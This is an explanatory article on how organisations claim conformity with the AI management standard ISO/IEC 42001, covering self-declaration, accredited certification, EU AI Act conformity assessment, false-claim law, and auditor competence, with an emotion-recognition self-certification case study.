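# Self-Declared Conformance and Accredited Certification for AI Management Standards

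## Self-declaration, certification and accreditation explained

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation governs the artificial intelligence it builds, sells or uses. Two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published it in December 2023. A company that adopts the standard can declare its conformity itself or pay an outside firm to audit it and issue a certificate. Only some of these firms have passed an inspection by an accreditation body.

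A hypothetical vendor, Larkfield, sells software that ranks job applicants. Larkfield could write on its website that its AI governance is "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001". It could instead write that it is "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", whether it bought the certificate from an accredited audit firm or from one that no accreditation body has assessed. A buyer who reads only the website cannot tell the two certificates apart.

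### Who vouches for whom

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), defines the terms used to sort these claims. Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. The terms distinguish assessments by the assessor's relationship to the thing being assessed.

An assessment is first-party when the organisation being assessed does the work, as when Larkfield's own compliance team compares the company's practices with the standard. It is still first-party if Larkfield hires a consultant, because the consultant acts on Larkfield's behalf and under its control. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a bank that sends its own staff because it is thinking of buying the software. Regulators and consumer groups are also second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user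 interest.

An attestation is a statement that the requirements have been fulfilled, made after someone has reviewed the evidence and decided that it demonstrates this. ISO/IEC 17000 uses "declaration" for a first-party attestation and "certification" for a third-party one, and has no separate word for a second-party one. Larkfield's "aligned with" claim is a self-declaration only in a loose sense, because it cites the standard without stating that Larkfield meets every requirement. Even a full attestation does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

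Accreditation is also a third-party attestation, but of the certification body's competence, impartiality and consistency in specific activities. The accreditation body assesses the certification body, which audits Larkfield, and Larkfield shows its certificate to customers. ISO writes standards but takes no part in this process and issues no certificates, so nobody can truthfully claim certification "by ISO".

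Accreditation covers specific activities, so a firm may be accredited to certify information-security systems but not AI management systems. If that firm issues Larkfield an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certificate is unaccredited, even if the firm is reputable.

Accreditation bodies inspect certifiers' records and watch their auditors at work, as the auditor Denise Robitaille describes in IAF's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017). (IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, was the world association of accreditation bodies until a successor took over in 2026.) For AI, ISO/IEC (2025) added a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers. Larkfield pays the certification body, which pays the accreditation body. ISO/IEC 17000 defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, so a fee does not by itself turn a third party into a first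 party, though whether it biases an auditor's judgement is an empirical question.

Opinions differ on how much accreditation adds. Robitaille considers unaccredited certificates of questionable value, though she grants that some auditors at unaccredited firms do good work. Her criticism is unsurprising, since her article appeared on the website of the accreditors' association. ISO is milder, saying that accreditation is optional and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO seems right on this point, since a customer can infer from missing accreditation only that no outside body has vouched for the auditor, not that the audit was bad.

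### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to govern its AI. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements.

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
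|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role for the AI systems it handles (provider, developer, user and so on), whose expectations count, and where the management system's boundaries lie |
| 5. Leadership | Issue an AI policy from top management and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, design the risk and impact assessments, choose controls, set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
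| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and risk treatment planned under clause 6 |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor the management system, run internal audits, hold management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities, deal with their causes, keep improving |

Readers who know ISO/IEC 27001, the counterpart standard for information security, will recognise the headings because ISO's management-system standards share a template with identical clause numbers and titles. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, describes the two standards as siblings, neither derived from the other.

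Most of the AI-specific content is in clause 6. Larkfield first sets its own risk criteria, including the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. It then designs a risk assessment that would give consistent and comparable results if repeated. The assessment must identify the risks that affect Larkfield's AI objectives, estimate their likelihood where possible, and work out the consequences for the company, individuals and society. Larkfield then compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

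Larkfield must also carry out a separate AI system impact assessment to determine how the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of its software could affect individuals, groups and societies, given the setting and the jurisdiction. For software that ranks applicants, an obvious foreseeable misuse is a recruiter treating the ranking as the decision. Larkfield must document the assessment's results and take them into account in the risk assessment, but it does not have to publish them.

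The next step is treatment, in which Larkfield chooses the controls it needs and checks them against Annex A, a reference list, to make sure it has omitted nothing necessary. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls in Annex A under nine objectives. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, summarises the nine areas as AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. NIST, the US standards institute, has compared its own AI risk framework with ISO/IEC 42001, and the individual controls it lists include verification and validation, technical documentation, and communication of incidents.

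Larkfield records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded. No company has to adopt all 38 controls. A company may leave one out if, for example, its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

Two rivals can therefore hold certificates to the same standard with different controls, risk tolerances and scopes. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the "organisation" that seeks a certificate may be a single department of a larger one, so Larkfield could have its applicant-ranking team audited and leave out its new interview chatbot. To know what a certificate covers, a reader needs both its scope and its statement of applicability.

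### Management system versus product

A product test measures the product itself. A tester could run one version of Larkfield's software on several thousand applications, compare how often equally qualified men and women rank near the top, and pass or fail that version against a threshold. A management-system audit examines how Larkfield governs the software. The controls include verification and validation, but Larkfield does the testing and chooses the measures. Davies finds that the standard gives little detail and has no prescriptive requirements about the use of AI.

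One tool for examining a single system is the AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a detailed questionnaire that an assessor uses to examine the system's technical properties step by step. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) uses this catalogue. A management-system audit can differ greatly from this kind of assessment. AIQI Consortium thinks a newly formed company may even be able to pursue certification before it is fully operational, provided that its procedures, policies and governance structures exist and it can produce evidence of them.

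Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) state in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that a certificate attests to a documented and audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

On safety, the main reason is that Larkfield itself decided how much risk was acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 also notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended effect. Its introduction says that systems that learn continuously change their behaviour during use, which can happen after the audit. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, adds that the standard prescribes no architecture for these systems and assigns no security levels to their components. *CEDAR-42001* proposes a method that leaves the audit finding unchanged and provides a separate diagnosis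 of the system.

Clause 5 requires Larkfield to commit to meeting applicable requirements, but that commitment does not show that it complies with the law. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for individual systems and their uses, and it lists employment, which includes recruitment, as a high-risk area. A certificate for the management system therefore does not establish whether the ranking software complies. CEN, one of the European standards committees, approved ISO/IEC 42001 without modification as a European standard on 13 March 2026. But the Act grants a presumption of conformity only for harmonised standards with references in the EU's Official Journal, and Darapaneni and colleagues, writing in October 2026, do not count ISO/IEC 42001 among them. A different European standard, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems, was published in July 2026. Anda Bologa of CEPA,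 a policy research centre, reported the following month that it would carry the presumption once the European Commission formally recognised it.

Larkfield has to examine how its rankings affect individuals and groups. The standard does not define a fair ranking or set a maximum disparity, so an auditor has no such criterion to check the software against.

The certificate still has value. Darapaneni and colleagues think it can serve as evidence of due care in a negligence claim, and Bologa thinks its commercial value comes from having had any outside review at all. It is also reasonable to theorise that good processes yield good products. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* applies this theory to the quality-management standard, stating that a certified organisation should consistently provide products that meet customer and legal requirements within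 the scope of its certificate. The document also warns that certification does not ensure perfect conformity or imply a superior product, and it offers no data on whether certification achieves the expected outcomes.

### Selection effect and treatment effect

Suppose someone collected data on AI vendors and found that certified vendors had fewer serious incidents than uncertified ones. The gap could be a selection effect, meaning that careful companies are more likely to seek certification. It could also be a treatment effect, if preparing for the audit and facing the auditor again every year changed how the companies behave. Both effects can operate at once, in which case the gap is their sum.

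Some invented figures make the arithmetic plain. Uncertified vendors average five serious incidents a year and certified vendors two, a gap of three. If the certified vendors would have averaged four without the certificate, then certification prevented two incidents per vendor and selection accounts for the remaining one. If they would have averaged two anyway, the whole gap is selection. In general, with Y₁ for a vendor's incidents when it holds a certificate, Y₀ for its incidents when it does not, and bars for averages:

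Ȳ₀(uncertified) − Ȳ₁(certified) = [Ȳ₀(certified) − Ȳ₁(certified)] + [Ȳ₀(uncertified) − Ȳ₀(certified)]

The first bracket is the treatment effect on the certified vendors, counted as incidents avoided, and the second is the selection effect. Both include the incident record that certified vendors would have had without certification. Nobody can observe that record, so researchers have to estimate it from experiments, changes over time or comparisons with similar companies. They have little data for AI so far, because accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024–2025 and, as *LAAF* notes, evidence on adoption remains limited. Older standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 have a longer track record.

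A buyer choosing between Larkfield and an uncertified rival may not care which effect is at work. On the invented figures, it should expect two incidents from Larkfield and five from the rival either way. It needs the certificate to predict conduct, preferably beyond what it could already guess from the vendor's size and history. But the cause matters if enough buyers insist on certificates, because careless vendors will then start to acquire them and the selection effect will shrink. It also matters when a buyer orders an existing supplier to get certified, because the buyer is then relying on certification to improve the supplier's conduct, which is a treatment effect.

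A regulator that made certification compulsory would also be betting that it prevents incidents, but on a larger scale. If certified vendors have fewer incidents only because careful vendors choose to certify, then under compulsion the careless vendors would still have five incidents a year and would also have to pay for audits. Buyers would lose a useful signal, because every vendor would hold the certificate. If certification did prevent incidents among vendors that volunteered, compulsion might help, although companies forced to certify may change less than those that chose to. A regulator deciding only which vendors to inspect first could use voluntary certification as a guide even if it prevents no incidents.

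## What a company commits to when it declares conformity itself

Larkfield can say a good deal about its AI governance before it pays any auditor, but how much it promises depends on its wording. ISO/IEC 42001 does not define "informed by" or "aligned with", so these phrases mean whatever a reasonable reader takes them to mean. A supplier's formal declaration, however, must contain the items listed in a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 17050.

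### From "informed by" to a signed declaration

| Claim | What Larkfield asserts | Evidence it must keep | Who signs | Could an outsider show it false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Informed by ISO/IEC 42001" | Someone there consulted the standard | None | Nobody | Hardly ever |
| "Aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" | Its practices resemble the standard's, to an unstated degree | None | Nobody | Only if its practices plainly contradict the standard |
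| "Compliant with ISO/IEC 42001" | It meets every applicable requirement | No set file, though advertising law may expect a basis for the claim | Usually nobody | Yes, by finding one unmet requirement, which usually takes internal records |
| Published self-assessment | Its answers to a list of specific questions are true | Depends on the register | Usually the company, not a named person | Yes, answer by answer, where the practice is visible from outside |
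| Declaration under ISO/IEC 17050 | A named product or system meets listed requirements | A file of supporting test, inspection or audit results | A named person with authority to sign | Yes, given access to the file |

"Compliant" is a stronger claim than "aligned", though the two words sound similar. Suppose Larkfield has an AI policy, a risk assessment and a set of controls, but has never run the internal audit that clause 9 requires. It could still say it is aligned with the standard, because that doesn't specify how closely its practices match, but a claim to be compliant would be false. Few people could discover this, because the evidence is in Larkfield's own files. A former employee, a regulator with power to demand documents or an opponent in a lawsuit might find it, but an ordinary customer would not.

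Companies also praise standards without claiming to conform to them. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company in London, told CEPA that standards "gave us structure around AI-specific risk management, data security, and privacy." He was explaining why his company uses standards. Taken alone, his remark shows only that standards influenced Synthesia, which could be equally true of a company that met half the clauses.

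A declaration under ISO/IEC 17050 can cover a product, a process or a management system, so Larkfield could issue one for its AI management system without hiring a certification body. The declaration must identify the issuer and what it covers, state that the system conforms, list the relevant standards, and give the date and place of issue and any limits on validity. It must also carry the name, function and signature of an authorised person. Larkfield must base the declaration on assessment results, which may come from its own staff, a customer or an outside laboratory. It also needs a procedure for re-examining the declaration when the system or the standard changes.

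Part 2 of ISO/IEC 17050 covers the supporting file, which describes the object of the declaration, the assessment methods and the results in enough detail to trace the declaration back to its evidence. Larkfield does not have to publish the file. A buyer who receives the declaration knows what Larkfield asserts and who answers for it, but has to ask for the evidence, and would do well to write the right to request it into the contract.

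### Frameworks without certificates, and registers of self-assessments

For some frameworks, a company has little choice but to describe its own position. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and, as CEPA points out, has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001. It groups desirable outcomes under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and each organisation decides which outcomes matter for its uses of AI. Since the framework sets no pass mark, "compliant with the NIST framework" has no agreed meaning. A consultancy can still sell an opinion on whether a company complies, but it has to choose the criteria itself.

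Microsoft built its 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* around the same four functions. A reader can look up what the company describes doing under each heading, which is more useful than a bare claim of alignment. However, the reader cannot conclude from the headings that Microsoft achieves every outcome beneath them. To make that easier to check, a company could publish what NIST calls a profile, a record of which outcomes it has reached and which it is still working towards.

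Registries make self-assessments easier to compare. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public registry called STAR and has extended it to AI. At the first level of STAR for AI, a company answers a questionnaire based on the Alliance's catalogue of AI controls and publishes the answers. Outside assessors are involved only at the second level. If Larkfield submitted a questionnaire, it would have to commit itself on each control, and a customer who later learned that one answer was untrue could point to the exact line. The listing would show that Larkfield gave those answers, but it would not be a certificate, and a hurried buyer could easily mistake a "STAR registered" badge for one.

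### Binding self-declaration in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes self-declaration a legal act for many high-risk AI systems. The provider first decides for itself whether its system is high-risk. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) explain in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* that the Act exempts a system in one of the high-risk areas listed in Annex III if it performs a narrow procedural task or does not significantly influence a decision, provided that it does not profile people. Larkfield's software evaluates applicants from their personal data, which is profiling, so it does not qualify for the exemption.

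Article 43 determines who assesses the system. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider assesses it itself. Under Annex VII, the provider submits its quality-management system and technical documentation to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications | The provider chooses internal control or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
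| Biometric systems where the provider has not, or where no such standards exist | A notified body, or a public authority in its place for some police and migration uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III areas, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure | The provider, by internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law specifies, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

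The dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to delay them, so providers of Annex III systems do not have to sign anything yet. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

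Internal control consists of three checks. Larkfield must verify that its quality-management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It must also examine its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it must verify that its design process and its plans for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and keeps the declaration and documentation for ten years. By issuing the declaration, Larkfield takes responsibility for the software's compliance.

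That commits Larkfield to much more than a statement on its website would, but nobody outside the company has to examine the software before it goes on sale. A notified body would examine the technical documentation, could have access to the training and test data, and could run its own tests. For applicant-ranking software, the Act relies instead on market surveillance authorities, which can demand the documentation afterwards.

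### What a harmonised standard adds

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption of conformity carried by a harmonised standard moves the burden of proof to the authorities. If Larkfield could show that it had followed a harmonised standard on data governance, an inspector would have to show why that was not good enough, whereas without a standard Larkfield would have to persuade the inspector that its training data met the Act's requirements. Under Article 40, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the presumption applies only as far as the standards "cover those requirements or obligations".

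According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, appeared first. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October.

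EN 18286 therefore helps Larkfield with the first of its three checks, but it gives no presumption that the ranking software is accurate, that its data are suitable or that recruiters can oversee it properly. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, considers ISO/IEC 42001 a foundation for the risk- and quality-management systems that the Act requires, though one that does not cover some EU-specific requirements.

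A harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof, so it matters who writes it and whether outsiders can follow the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed that concern on 27 November.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no harmonised standards to follow, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission points them to a voluntary Code of Practice instead. Signing the code is a public commitment and may make compliance easier to demonstrate, but it does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

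### Self-certifying an emotion recogniser

In 2025, Autischer and two colleagues in Graz, Austria, tried self-assessment on RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and a film changes course according to the emotion detected. They assessed its open-source software with the Fraunhofer catalogue, the questionnaire described earlier, and could not certify it. The original developers had moved on, and nobody had disclosed which trained model the installation used or which emotions it had learned, so the researchers assumed both. They also found that the catalogue covers documents but never addresses code directly, and that it gives little guidance on how to answer its questions.

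In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, published in January 2026, the same team rebuilt the software so they could test and change it. They again covered two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. They left out autonomy and data protection for lack of time, although they had rated those as medium risks too.

The rebuilt baseline sorted faces into four categories (anger, fear, calm and surprise) and was right 53.88% of the time. Testing then revealed something the original accuracy figures did not show: the model often picked the right emotion while giving it barely more probability than the other three. Its average confidence was about 27%, compared with 25% for an even split across four categories. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the four-category maximum of ln 4, or about 1.386.

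The team enlarged the network, added a third set of images and labelled the faces by gender, race and age.

| | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

These are real measurements, and the team published its code, so outsiders can check them. The researchers changed the images as well as the model, so the accuracy figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison. The rise in confidence is also less reassuring than the study suggests. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all the test images, the new model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten points. The old model was underconfident and the new one may be overconfident, but the assessment counts the change as a gain in reliability.

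The team had to judge for itself whether the model was good enough. It compared the model's 68.19% accuracy with a minimum of 60%, a figure that comes from no law or harmonised standard. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces and 62% for African-American faces, and the researchers called the largest racial gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy fell to 45.61%. The researchers did not fix this because they could find no more training images of older people and because older people are not the installation's main audience, but they said other uses would require a solution first. The demographic labels used in these comparisons were estimates from a software tool.

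Another assessor could have accepted the same numbers for an art installation and refused them for a system that screens travellers. The study is weak as an attestation because the people who built the model also decided which gaps to tolerate. They acknowledge this limitation when they write that independent certification would add validation, and they do not claim legal conformity. Article 43 would not let a commercial provider self-certify this kind of system today, because emotion recognition falls under biometrics and the standards that would allow internal control for it do not yet exist.

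### The case for self-declaration

The Graz study gives some support to the argument from inside knowledge. In the first attempt, the researchers worked from old documents and guessed at what was missing. In the second, they had the code and the data, and they found a fault that didn't appear in the documents. A company's own engineers start with that access, but an outside auditor who was given it could have run the same tests. The study also provides little evidence about self-interest, since the team had no sales that depended on the result.

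Cost is a stronger argument for self-declaration. CEPA expects that large companies can absorb the cost of following both the international and the European standards, and that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. Self-declaration removes the auditor's fee, but a company that takes ISO/IEC 17050 or Annex VI seriously still has to pay for gathering evidence, and working through the Fraunhofer catalogue was slow even for willing researchers. If a company spends very little on declaring conformity, the most likely reason is that it skipped the testing.

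Speed matters more for AI than for most products because vendors change their models so often. Larkfield could retest a new version and reissue its declaration in the same week, without waiting for an auditor. This is an advantage if Larkfield does retest. Keeping an old declaration in place for a new model is worse than having none, and a company under pressure to release has a strong incentive to decide that the change was too small to require a retest.

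Defenders of self-declaration also point to the signature, since a person who must answer for a statement has reason to be careful. The strength of that reason depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of a provider's duties, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. Suppose Larkfield has a turnover of €10 million and could save €200,000 by skipping its tests. Its maximum fine is €300,000, so on money alone the fine deters it only if the chance of paying in full is above two in three. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a fine of up to €300 million, so a chance above one in 1,500 would deter it from skipping tests to save the same amount.

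This calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and an order to withdraw the product, any of which could cost Larkfield more than the fine. Even so, liability probably works best on large, visible companies, while compliance by small ones depends almost entirely on inspection. Inspectors' checks in other markets, covered later, give an idea of how often such declarations are accurate. Internal control seems defensible where authorities do inspect and the harm is reversible, but less so for software that can reject thousands of applicants who never learn why.

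### How the law treats a false claim

Even without signing a declaration, a company can break the law by making a misleading claim on its website. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and concerns something that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

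"ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is false if Larkfield has no certificate. "Aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" is harder to challenge, but the FTC considers the overall impression a claim gives. If Larkfield prints that phrase inside a round seal with a tick, and reasonable buyers take the seal for a certificate, the FTC may find the claim deceptive even if the words are literally true.

The closest precedents come from Privacy Shield, a former arrangement under which US companies certified their own handling of personal data from Europe. The FTC brought a series of cases against companies that claimed to take part but had let their registration lapse or never completed it. These cases were fairly easy because the government kept a list of participants. Claims about an AI system's quality are harder to disprove, but the FTC has pursued them too. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition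 software, of advertising its product as free of gender and racial bias without the evidence to support this. A first violation of section 5 usually results in an order to stop, not a fine. Sellers to the US government face a separate risk under the False Claims Act.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including displaying a quality mark without authorisation and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. Courts and authorities can also require a trader to prove its factual claims. However, the directive protects consumers, and Larkfield's customers are employers. They would have to rely on the EU's separate rules against misleading advertising to businesses, on national law or on their contracts.

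Since September 2026, the EU has banned traders from showing consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority created it or it is based on a certification scheme with independent monitoring. The rule covers social as well as environmental characteristics, so it could arguably ban a "fair AI" badge that a company awards to its own consumer app.

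## What an accredited auditor must know and examine

To get an accredited certificate, Larkfield has to open its offices and files to outsiders, and two standards govern what they do there. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July of that year, adds requirements for AI. ISO charges for both, but India's accreditation board for certifiers reproduces most of their clauses in a checklist dated April 2026, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. (NABCB is the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies.)

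A certifier that wants accreditation for AI writes beside each clause which part of its own manuals covers it, and the board's assessors mark the entry as compliant or not. The clauses are good evidence of the minimum an accredited certifier must do, but they don't show how well its auditors do it.

### From application to certificate

In its application, Larkfield lists the scope it wants, its sites and staff, any outsourced work that affects conformity, and any consultant who helped with the management system. The certifier checks whether it has the competence for the job. If it declines, it has to give its reasons.

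Larkfield can still have its applicant-ranking team certified and leave out its interview chatbot, but ISO/IEC 42006 limits how narrowly it can define the scope. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects them. Larkfield's risk assessment must also cover connections to services outside the scope, such as a shared database. If the chatbot's scores are used in the ranking, the auditors should expect to find that link in the assessment, even though they will not audit the chatbot.

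Before the auditors arrive, Larkfield learns their names, may object to any of them for a valid reason, and agrees the dates. Accredited audits are therefore normally announced. A certifier may come at short notice to investigate a complaint, respond to changes or follow up on a suspended client, but it must tell clients beforehand the conditions for such visits.

In stage 1, which deals with design, the auditors read the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether Larkfield is ready for a full audit. According to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a British certification body, the visit usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management. The auditors must warn Larkfield of anything that could count as a nonconformity at stage 2, and the certifier must consider how long Larkfield needs to fix it before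 setting the date for stage 2.

At stage 2 the auditors check whether Larkfield does what its documents say. ISO/IEC 42006 gives them three aims: to determine whether the management system is effective, to make sure that Larkfield has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, and to determine whether it has met the objectives it set for itself. If Larkfield never set a target for fair rankings, the auditors cannot find that it missed one, though they could ask why its risk assessment did not lead to one.

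The auditors gather evidence by methods that include interviewing staff, observing work and reading records. They examine only samples, so they can miss problems by chance. Suppose Larkfield's procedure requires a signed validation report for every release of its software, and three of last year's 12 releases have none. An auditor who picks four releases at random will miss all three with probability (9 × 8 × 7 × 6)/(12 × 11 × 10 × 9), or about 25%. If only one report is missing, the chance of overlooking it is 67%. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but sets no sample size. It also requires the team to tell the client at the closing meeting that the evidence came from a sample, and to include the same warning in the audit report.

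An auditor who finds a missing report records a nonconformity against a specific requirement and describes the evidence. She may not record it as an "opportunity for improvement" instead. She also may not suggest the cause or the remedy, which Larkfield has to work out for itself. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One missing report would probably be minor, while a year without any validation would be major.

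Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that Larkfield has corrected any major nonconformity and dealt with its cause. For a minor one, it only has to accept Larkfield's plan for doing so, so a newly certified company may have known faults it has not yet fixed. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

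The auditors then recommend whether to grant the certificate, but somebody who took no part in the audit decides. This guards against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client or doesn't want to disappoint it. It protects less against an audit that missed something, because the person deciding works mainly from what the auditors wrote down.

### After the certificate

A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, the first time within 12 months of the certification decision. In the third year they audit every requirement again for recertification, and they must finish before the certificate expires.

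A surveillance audit does not have to cover the whole management system, but it must include Larkfield's internal audits and management review, its handling of complaints and earlier nonconformities, any changes, and its use of the certificate in marketing. Joe Sigman of Schellman, an American certification body, reports in *ISO 42001* (2025) that these audits usually concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 of the standard and a sample of the Annex A controls.

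Auditors also face less checking between the initial audit and recertification. If the team leader reaches a positive conclusion, the certifier may keep the certificate in force without an independent review. The certifier must monitor its auditors' reports and have a system for passing major nonconformities to someone else, so a second person needs to make a decision only if the auditor reports something serious.

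Larkfield could replace its ranking model the week after a surveillance audit. Its contract with the certifier requires it to report without delay anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples that NABCB reproduces include a change of owner, changes in key staff and major changes to processes, but not a new model. Larkfield could argue that its processes are the same whichever model it uses. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to adapt their surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems and to justify the programme. A careful certifier could use that rule to demand notice of new models or to visit more often, but the rule does not set an interval shorter than a year.

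If Larkfield refuses a surveillance audit or persistently fails to meet the requirements, the certifier must suspend the certificate, which is then temporarily invalid. Suspensions seldom last more than six months. After that, the certifier withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope.

### What each auditor must know

The British standards body justifies special rules on competence in BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) by pointing out that AI certification is a new market. Under these rules, each auditor needs:

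- education or professional training equivalent to university level, in no particular subject;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three complete management-system audits, within the last five years and under supervision;
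- continuing professional development in AI and auditing.

The wording does not make clear whether the year of AI work may count as one of the four. The auditor need not have spent that year building or testing anything. A data-protection lawyer with a year of advising on AI projects could meet the experience requirement, and so could an engineer who trained image classifiers in 2019. The prior audits may be of any management system, such as quality management under ISO 9001, so an auditor can join an AI audit team without having seen an AI audit.

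These entry conditions are modest, but ISO/IEC 42006 adds a long list of subjects. Every auditor has to know certain subjects on the list, and the team can divide up the rest.

| Subject | Every auditor | The team between them |
|---|---|---|
| AI | General concepts, terminology and life cycle; how companies govern AI | Algorithms, data science and machine learning |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Its requirements and the documents it calls for | Every control in Annex A and how to implement it |
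| Risk | Risks typical of the client's sector | Risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias |
| The client's work | The sector's terms, processes and technologies | Software development and the sector's codes of conduct on trustworthy AI |
| Law | No separate requirement | Legal obligations that apply to AI |
| Auditing | Audit principles; how to monitor and evaluate an AI management system | Tracing signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system responsible |

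Machine learning and bias, the subjects that matter most for judging Larkfield's software, are in the right-hand column. On a team of three, one member could supply all the knowledge of both. This is sensible as long as that person examines the validation reports and the others interview managers. The team leader is supposed to assign the work by competence. An auditor who works alone must know everything in both columns.

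A certifier can also bring in a technical expert who is not an auditor, but an auditor must direct and accompany the expert. AIQI Consortium mentions using such experts to assess whether an AI system meets evaluation criteria, for instance in language processing.

The certifier largely decides how deep an auditor's knowledge must go. ISO/IEC 42006 lists the subjects and requires each certifier to define the criteria for them, taking account of the client's technology and its use, such as image recognition or fraud detection. Two accredited certifiers could therefore expect quite different levels of machine learning knowledge from their auditors, provided both satisfy their accreditation bodies.

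Reviewers of the audit report must meet the same conditions as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision can have less specialized knowledge, as long as someone else does the review. Whoever handles the application, chooses the team and sets the audit time also faces lighter requirements. In the final draft ISO circulated before publication, a table of required knowledge has no entry for that person under the client's products and processes, the heading that includes machine learning. Someone with only a general grasp of AI may therefore decide how much specialist knowledge Larkfield's audit needs.

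Whether better-qualified auditors find more is a question for experiments and field studies, covered later. The rules assume that they do.

### Team leaders who have never audited AI management

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the person who leads the audit to have taken part in all stages of at least three management-system audits, supervised by an experienced auditor who had conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people could have met that condition in 2025, because accredited certification had barely begun and hardly any auditors had enough experience to supervise.

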